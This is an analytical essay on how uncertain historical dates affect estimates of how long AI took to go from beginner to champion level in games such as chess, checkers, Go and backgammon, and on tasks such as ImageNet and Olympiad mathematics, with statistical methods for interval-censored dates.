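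AI Impacts' date of 2006 comes from the Swedish rating list, whose uncertainty could shift the date by a few years. Kramnik also lost his second match against Deep Fritz 4–2 that year. His defeat was statistically no more decisive than Kasparov's, because two losses and four draws in six games give an interval of about −15 to +310 rating points for the computer's advantage. But it agreed with a rating list based on thousands of games, while no such evidence supported the match result in 1997.

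Kramnik thought that beating a top program in 2006 was difficult but still possible. He believed it had become impossible within two or three years, and he was sure that people had no chance by around 2010. His estimate is the best available date for the last test, since top players had largely stopped playing serious matches against programs on equal terms.

| Test of champion level | Checkers | Chess |
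|---|---|---|
| Wins a title or match | August 1994, by forfeit; January 1995, over the board | May 1997, in a match with no title at stake |
| Beats the titleholder | April 1994, against Oldbury; never in a completed match against Tinsley | May 1997 |
| Has a higher rating than every human | By early 1996, counting only active players | 2006 |
| Is reliably stronger over many games | By 1996 | Between 2006 and 2010 |

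The checkers dates are close together because Chinook kept playing after its disputed title. Its developers entered it in tournaments, accepted challenges and let the federation rate it, which produced better evidence within two years. In chess, Deep Blue stopped playing after it won the 1997 rematch, and ordinary programs took about nine years to produce similar evidence. The gap between 1997 and 2006 may therefore partly reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of ability. If IBM had entered Deep Blue in tournaments for a year, the results might have led historians to agree on a date in the late 1990s, or to regard the rematch win as luck.

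When estimating how long machines took to match the best human play, it is best to treat 1997 as the earliest date with serious evidence and 2006 as the first with broad support. A compiler who needs a single year should first choose a test for champion level, then apply it to every game in the list.

### How the human standard moves

All of these tests compare machines with people, but people change, and some learned to beat computers. David Bronstein, who had played for the world chess championship in 1951, scored four wins and two losses against programs at a tournament in The Hague in 1990. He then found that giving up a pawn often led them to make bad moves, and in 1992 and 1993 he scored 11½ out of 12 at the same event, although he was almost 70. The programs were also improving, and in 1993 the computers as a group finished ahead of the humans for the first time, by 98½ to 93½. Whether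 the machines had passed their opponents by then depends on whether one goes by the group total or by Bronstein's games.

Learning about machines could also hurt a player's results. For his 1997 match, Kasparov followed what he called the conventional wisdom about beating computers and chose quiet openings that he rarely played against people. This worked only in the first game. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had handicapped himself, so the score may understate how well he could have done with his usual openings.

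Other players used programs to improve their chess in general. In 1995, Kramnik first saw how useful they were while helping Kasparov prepare for a title match. Programs were fairly weak then, but they caught blunders that even Kasparov made in his analysis. IBM credits better training software with much of India's later success in chess, and says Veselin Topalov used one of its supercomputers to prepare for his 2010 title match.

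AI Impacts suspects that chess programs raised Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, and cites his praise for AlphaZero as support. But Carlsen reached that peak in 2014, and DeepMind didn't unveil AlphaZero until 2017, so it can't have helped him. Earlier programs probably did, though nobody can tell how much from this one example.

If players get stronger by studying with machines, each new program has to beat better opponents, and the measured date when programs pass the best humans comes later. The program that passed Kasparov's peak rating in 2006 was measured against a standard set partly by people who had trained with computers for a decade. The effect on the chess date seems small, since using Carlsen's peak rating instead of Kasparov's moves it by a year at most. The effect could be larger in a game where people learn quickly from a program they can't yet beat.

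### Who judges the claim now

Checkers federations had rules about titles, and in chess anyone could at least replay the moves. Recent claims about AI often concern work that has no opponent or rating, so someone has to grade it, and sometimes the company making the claim chooses the graders.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental AI system had solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the minimum for a gold medal.

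The Olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its answers separately, reported that they all agreed, and published the proofs. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that outsiders did not have access to the official marking scheme and that no one could claim a medal without it. A score one point lower would have earned silver instead of gold.

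His objection is correct about the medal, although he worked for a competitor. It matters less for judging ability, because anyone with enough training can read the published proofs, and a system that scored 34 would have been almost exactly as good at mathematics as one that scored 35. The official marks also had limits. The Olympiad's president said that the Olympiad could not check the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a contestant's result could change completely with more time, or if the best of several attempts could be submitted. Exhibition matches raise the same questions about conditions.

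A gold medal is also below champion level, since 67 of the 630 contestants won gold in 2025 and five had perfect scores. By the definitions used for games, the two companies had shown that their systems were at expert level among very strong students, who are not yet research mathematicians.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores in 2026. These are stronger claims than those of 2025, because a perfect score would match the best contestants. They need the same evidence: the full answers, who marked them, and the time and number of attempts allowed. If official markers did not grade the answers and outsiders can't read them, a compiler should list the result only as a claim.

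OpenAI went further in September 2026 by both defining the level and judging whether its systems had reached it. In *Research acceleration*, it said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

OpenAI is in a good position to make the measurement because it can see how its own researchers use the system on real projects, which outsiders can't. But Help Net Security's report on the announcement noted that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, since OpenAI never claimed the system worked alone, and human interns need help too. But it makes the level hard to determine, because stepping in could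 mean correcting one small error or rescuing a failing project, and a supervisor would call the intern competent only in the first case.

None of the four tests can settle this claim. There is no titleholder to beat, no rating list and no record of games, and "intern" is a weaker standard than expert level in chess. OpenAI could make the claim testable by giving the same tasks to human interns with the same amount of supervision, and having outside researchers grade both sets of results without knowing which was which. Until someone does that, September 2026 is only the date on which OpenAI said it had met its own standard.

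## How errors in dates become errors in durations

Suppose programs first reached the lower level of a task between the dates a1 and a2, and the upper level between c1 and c2. The traversal time, T, was shortest if they reached the lower level as late as possible and the upper level as early as possible. It was longest in the opposite case:

c1 − a2 ≤ T ≤ c2 − a1

The range for T is as wide as the two date ranges added together. Sometimes one of the four date limits is missing. If it is the earliest possible start, T has a minimum but no maximum, and if it is the latest possible start, T has a maximum but no minimum.

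Getting a typical figure from these limits takes an assumption about where the true dates lie. The simplest is that every date in a range is equally likely and that the two errors are independent. With wa = a2 − a1 and wc = c2 − c1:

mean of T = (c1 + c2)/2 − (a1 + a2)/2

variance of T = (wa² + wc²)/12

A date equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w has a variance of w²/12. When one date is subtracted from another to get a duration, and their errors are independent, the duration's variance is the sum of the two dates' variances. Its standard deviation is the square root of that sum.

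Because the formula squares the widths, the wider range adds far more uncertainty to the duration. In Go, the start could fall anywhere in the 19 years from 1968 to 1987, while the end falls in 2016 or 2017. Settling the end date would lower the standard deviation of the duration only from 5.49 to 5.48 years. Halving the start range would lower it to about 2.8 years.

Chess programs reached beginner level between 1957 and 1967 and champion level between 1997 and 2006, so going from beginner to champion level took 30 to 49 years. AI Impacts published the maximum, 49 years. If the two dates are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the mean duration is 2001.5 − 1962, or 39.5 years, and the standard deviation is √((10² + 9²)/12), or about 3.9 years. Under these assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the duration was between about 32 and 47 years, and only a one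 in 180 chance that it was more than 48.

### Separate scenarios for chess

The standard deviation of 3.9 years is misleading because 1997 and 2006 are based on different definitions of champion level. In 1997 a machine beat the titleholder in a match, and in 2006 a program's rating passed the highest human rating. More research could make either date more certain, but it would not bring the two closer together. The mean of 39.5 years implies that programs reached champion level in mid-2001, which is wrong under both definitions.

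The two dates rest on different definitions, so each needs its own calculation. The table uses the same start range, 1957 to 1967, for both. The range of 2005 to 2007 allows for an error of about 50 points in the level of the Swedish rating list, and 2010 is the year by which Kramnik was sure that people had no chance.

| Test of champion level | End date | Shortest | Mean | Longest | Standard deviation |
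|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the titleholder | 1997 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Has a higher rating than every human | 2005–2007 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Is reliably stronger over many games | 2006–2010 | 39 | 46 | 53 | 3.1 |

The means differ by up to 11 years, nearly three times the standard deviation from the single calculation. Within each row, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the start date.

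That uncertainty is about a single fact, the date when a program first played at a rating of about 800. A range suits it better, but an even spread is still crude because Bernstein's program either reached that level in 1957 or didn't. Someone who gave it a 50% chance, and spread the other 50% evenly over the next ten years, would expect a start in mid-1959 and would add 2.5 years to every mean in the table.

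### Which way the errors push

If errors count as positive when a recorded date is too late, then:

recorded T = true T + error in the end date − error in the start date

If the start date is recorded too late, the crossing from amateur to champion level looks shorter than it was. This is the usual error where early programs left few records, as in Go. Claiming champion level too early, for example because of BKG's win over Villa in backgammon, has the same effect. The errors add up, so a history that takes its start dates from surviving records and its end dates from famous wins will tend to underestimate how long crossings took.

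Other errors make a crossing look longer than it was. The StarCraft start date of 1998 is right only if somebody wrote a decent program as soon as the game came out, and the chess start date of 1957 is right only if the first complete program already played like a beginner. A champion date can also be too late if nobody tests the best machine, which may have happened in chess after IBM retired Deep Blue. Because errors can go in both directions, their net effect has to be worked out for each game.

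Errors that affect both dates equally cancel, as equal publication delays do. A strict historian who accepts both levels late gets similar protection. In the variance formula this appears as an extra term:

variance of T = variance of start + variance of end − 2 × covariance

When the two dates tend to err in the same direction, the covariance is positive, and the uncertainty in the duration is smaller than the formula for independent errors gives.

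A duration can be badly wrong when its start and end dates come from reports with different delays. Maven took at most about eleven and a half years to go from expert to champion level at Scrabble, counting from its 1986 tournament. A compiler who dated both levels by Sheppard's 2002 thesis, which disclosed both, would get zero. A compiler who used the tournament for expert level and the thesis for champion level would get more than 15 years.

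In Go, secrecy shortened the apparent time from professional to champion level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post about how quickly AI might pass through the human range, gives six months as the time AI took to go from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee Sedol. Anyone who dated professional level from the publication of the Fan Hui result in January 2016 would have seen a gap of only about six weeks.

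### When backgammon programs reached beginner level

Grace gave a figure of about two decades for backgammon but no dates, and AI Impacts' index of crossing times has no page on the game. A start date therefore has to come from the record of Berliner's program BKG.

Berliner began work on the backgammon program BKG in 1974. *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, July 1977) reported that it played competently "at an intermediate level of skill" and solved many intermediate problems from books. It could handle doubling only once the two sides were racing home. A program at intermediate level has already passed beginner level, so programs first reached beginner level between 1974 and 1977, assuming that nobody had written a decent backgammon program before BKG.

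The tests support this, though less strongly than Berliner's description does. Version 8.0, from 1977, solved 45% of the 74 problems it could attempt in an intermediate instruction book, although Berliner had used those problems to tune it. A person who had just learned the rules would probably do worse. The program also won 56% of the points against the best commercial machine. Its two losses at the university championship are weak evidence against it, because the entrants were probably better than beginners.

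A stricter historian might count only wins against people. BKG's first recorded match wins came in May 1979, so the start would then fall between 1974 and 1979.

If the Villa match of July 1979 marks the end of the crossing, then under the stricter rule the program went from beating intermediate players to beating the world champion in just two months. That is a good reason to distrust the end date. Berliner still thought he was slightly better than his program, and *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, a news report on the match, describes him as an intermediate-level player.

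### Four games recomputed

The table gives the shortest and longest crossings the evidence allows, in years, next to the published figures. The longest crossings start with the first known program, on the assumption that it could already beat beginners. The first known checkers program was Christopher Strachey's, which AI Impacts says first ran in July 1951.

| Game | Lowest | Published | Highest |
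|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 32: beginner level first shown by the Nealey game of 1962; end with Chinook's title in 1994 | About 38: from the 1956 broadcast to the 1994 title | 45: Strachey's program of 1951 beat beginners; end with Chinook's top rating in 1996 |
| Backgammon, ending with the Villa match | 2: start in 1977, end in 1979 | None | 5: start in 1974, end in 1979 |
| Backgammon, judged by quality of play | 16: start in 1977; TD-Gammon's near-equality in 1993 is enough | About 20: no dates given | 24: start in 1974; end in 1998, when rollouts clearly favoured TD-Gammon |
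| Go | 29: start in 1987; end with the Lee Sedol match of 2016 | Over 30: start before 1987; end in 2017 | 49: the first program, in 1968, beat beginners; end in 2017 |
| StarCraft, to high professional level | No firm figure: nobody has named the first program to beat a newcomer | About 21, though 1998 to 2018 is 20 | 21: start in 1998; end with the Grandmaster result of 2019 |

The choice of end date has by far the largest effect in backgammon. The two sets of durations don't overlap, so an average of them wouldn't represent either set.

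The published duration is almost twenty years shorter for Go than for chess, mostly because of how Grace handled the missing evidence. The chess figure is at the top of its range, while the Go figure is near the bottom. If dates are spread evenly over their ranges, the mean duration is 39.5 years for chess, 39 for Go and 38.5 for checkers. These means may be close only by coincidence, since the even spread is just a convenient assumption.

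Go's minimum of 29 years also relies on informed guesses about the programs of 1987. Slate Star Codex gives twenty years, starting when programs lost to children even with a large handicap in their favour and ending with the Lee Sedol match. That implies a start in about 1996. Only one year of the difference from Grace's figure comes from the end date, and the rest comes from the start date. Either the children were much better than beginners, or the guesses overrated the programs of 1987.

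The maximum duration for StarCraft falls sharply if both dates must come from the same game. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so programs can't have taken much more than eight years to go from beginner level to beating MaNa in 2018.

### Three years for ImageNet

Errors in dates matter most when the crossing is short. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's level at classifying images. If each date could be a year off in either direction, the crossing took between one and five years. The same errors would change a crossing of 49 years by at most about 4%. Rounding to calendar years can by itself put the three-year figure off by almost a year, because events labelled 2012 and 2015 can be just over two to almost four years apart.

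ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In the test, a person or program makes five guesses per image from a list of 1,000 categories and gets the image right if one guess is correct. A contest held every year from 2010 gave programs precise scores, so nearly all the uncertainty in the dates comes from the human scores.

The human standard comes from very few people. For the lower level, AI Impacts' researchers and a few friends, five people in all, took the test with no time limit. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. For the upper level, AI Impacts used the better of two annotators whom Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues tested for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). This annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 with an error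 rate of 12.0%.

The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, counting only programs that trained on the contest's own images. A network reached about 4.5% in 2015. The date when AI matched humans therefore differs for each human score.

| Human standard | Error rate | First year a program did better |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five volunteers | 26% | 2011 |
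| Median volunteer | 19% | 2012 |
| Less practised annotator | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best volunteer | 11% | 2014 |
| More practised annotator | 5.1% | 2015 |
| At least one of the two annotators right | 2.4% | After 2015 |

Programs took four years to get from the weakest volunteer's score to the more practised annotator's, but only one year from the best volunteer's. The best volunteer did slightly better than the less practised annotator, so the duration measured between those two would be negative. The 2011 date for passing the weakest volunteer is especially uncertain, because the program's margin was only 0.2 percentage points and the contest changed its categories the next year.

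The 2015 date is not very firm either. With 1,500 images, the annotator's 5.1% error rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the network's 4.5% doesn't clearly beat even this one person. The 4.5% also came from the validation images, a different set from the one the annotator labelled.

More practice would probably have raised the human standard. About 24% of the more practised annotator's errors came from not realising that the right category was on the list, and another 37% came from failing to make fine distinctions, such as between the more than 120 breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues expected practice to reduce the first kind of error and specialists to reduce the second. If a better-trained person had set the upper level, programs would have reached it after 2015.

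Recent crossings are often just as short. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by 48.9 percentage points in a single year. At that speed, a program would take about seven months to go from the level of one human group to that of another scoring 30 points higher. If each date could be off by three months, the crossing could have taken anywhere from one to thirteen months, so recording only the year is no longer enough.

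### Splitting a crossing at expert level

Some questions need a crossing in two parts. Someone who wants to know whether progress slows down near the top has to compare the time from amateur to expert level with the time from expert to champion level. If a, m and c are the dates for the three levels:

amateur to expert = m − a

expert to champion = c − m

Dating expert level a year too late makes the time from amateur to expert a year too long and the time from expert to champion a year too short. This changes the difference between the two durations by two years but leaves the total time from amateur to champion the same.

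Backgammon has several possible dates for when AI first reached expert level. BKG played at the top of amateur level or the bottom of expert level in 1979. In about 1987, Tesauro and Sejnowski's *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* described networks that had learned from positions graded by a human expert and played at an "intermediate-to-advanced level". TD-Gammon was clearly playing at expert level by 1991.

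Suppose backgammon programs reached amateur level in 1977 and champion level in 1998, 21 years later. If they reached expert level in 1979, going from amateur to expert took 2 years and going from expert to champion took 19, so progress seems to have slowed drastically. If they reached expert level in 1987, the two stages took 10 and 11 years. If they reached it in 1991, the stages took 14 and 7 years, and progress seems to have sped up. The total is 21 years in all three cases, so even when the total is reliable, the durations of the two stages may not be.

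Uncertainty in the outer dates barely weakens this effect. If the start is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1974 and 1977, the middle between 1979 and 1991, and the end between 1993 and 1998, the lengths of the two parts have a correlation of about −0.9. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat them as two independent measurements of the speed of progress.

### Estimating from uncertain dates

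Statisticians call a date interval-censored when they know only that it falls between two other dates. A crossing is doubly interval-censored when this is true of both its start and end dates. *A scoping review of survival analysis methods for doubly interval censored data* (2026) found 52 relevant studies, mostly in medical research, where the dates of infection and first symptoms are often both interval-censored.

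The method estimates a distribution of durations across many cases. For games, it would start with a proposed distribution, F, where F(t) is the share of crossings that take t years or less. For each possible start date a, it calculates how likely the end was to fall between c1 and c2, then adds up the results:

likelihood ∝ sum over a from a1 to a2 of [F(c2 − a) − F(c1 − a)]

In chess, the crossing took 40 to 49 years if it started in 1957, and 30 to 39 years if it started in 1967. The researcher multiplies the likelihoods of all the games and looks for the distribution of durations that makes the product largest. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a study of how long people test positive for the coronavirus, describes this as the standard approach when every start date in the range is equally likely.

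Using the middle of each range as the true date can distort durations. *Comparison of incubation period distribution of human infections with MERS-CoV*, a study of another coronavirus, reports that doing this with infection dates overestimates incubation periods. For a single game, using the midpoint also hides how uncertain the dates are.

For short ranges, it is reasonable to assume that all start dates are equally likely. *Replacement dynamics and the pathogenesis of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants* makes this assumption for short windows, where nothing better is available. But *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that it fails over long ones, because infections become more or less common as an epidemic develops. The 19-year range in Go has a similar problem, since the programs presumably improved over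 that time. If the chance that they first reached beginner level in a given year rose steadily from zero in 1968 to a peak in 1987, the expected start would be late 1980 instead of mid-1977, and the expected crossing would be about 36 years instead of 39.

The method also can't correct for a list that leaves out unfinished crossings unless researchers model the omission. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls this right truncation and counts it among the three main biases in such data. AI Impacts published its estimates in October 2020, so a game that programs had entered at beginner level in 1998, such as StarCraft, could have a completed crossing only if it took 22 years or less, compared with 49 years for chess. Comparing old games with new ones in such a list would make crossings seem to be getting faster even if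 they weren't.

With only five games, these estimates would be very rough anyway, and existing methods work poorly on small samples, according to the 2026 review. The method also doesn't help with disputed definitions, so a researcher would have to run it separately for each test of champion level.

### Ranking games by speed

Two games can be ranked with confidence if the longest possible crossing in one is shorter than the shortest possible crossing in the other. Backgammon's crossing took at most 24 years, which is shorter than the minimums for checkers (32 years), chess (30) and Go (29). This holds for every end date in the table and for the wider range of start dates.

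StarCraft's crossing ends at professional level, so Go should be measured to the same point for a fair comparison. AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015. If the 1987 date for beginner-level Go programs is right, that crossing took at least 28 years, compared with at most 21 in StarCraft, so programs went from beginner to professional level faster in StarCraft. If Go programs instead reached beginner level in 1996, their crossing took only 19 years, and either game's could be the shorter one. StarCraft and backgammon can't be ranked, because StarCraft's crossing has no firm minimum duration and its maximum falls within backgammon's range.

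Where the ranges of possible durations for two games overlap, we can only estimate the probability that one took longer, and the definition of champion level can change which game that probability favors. Suppose each start date is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, which is 1951 to 1962 for checkers and 1957 to 1967 for chess. If champion level means a higher rating than every active player in checkers and every human so far in chess, there is about an 83% chance that chess took longer. If it means beating the titleholder, with the 1994 match against Oldbury as the end date for checkers, there is about a 71% chance that checkers took longer. AI Impacts' durations of 38 years for checkers and 49 for chess rely on different kinds of endpoint, a title won by forfeit in checkers and a rating list in chess, so the 11-year difference doesn't measure which game was harder for machines.
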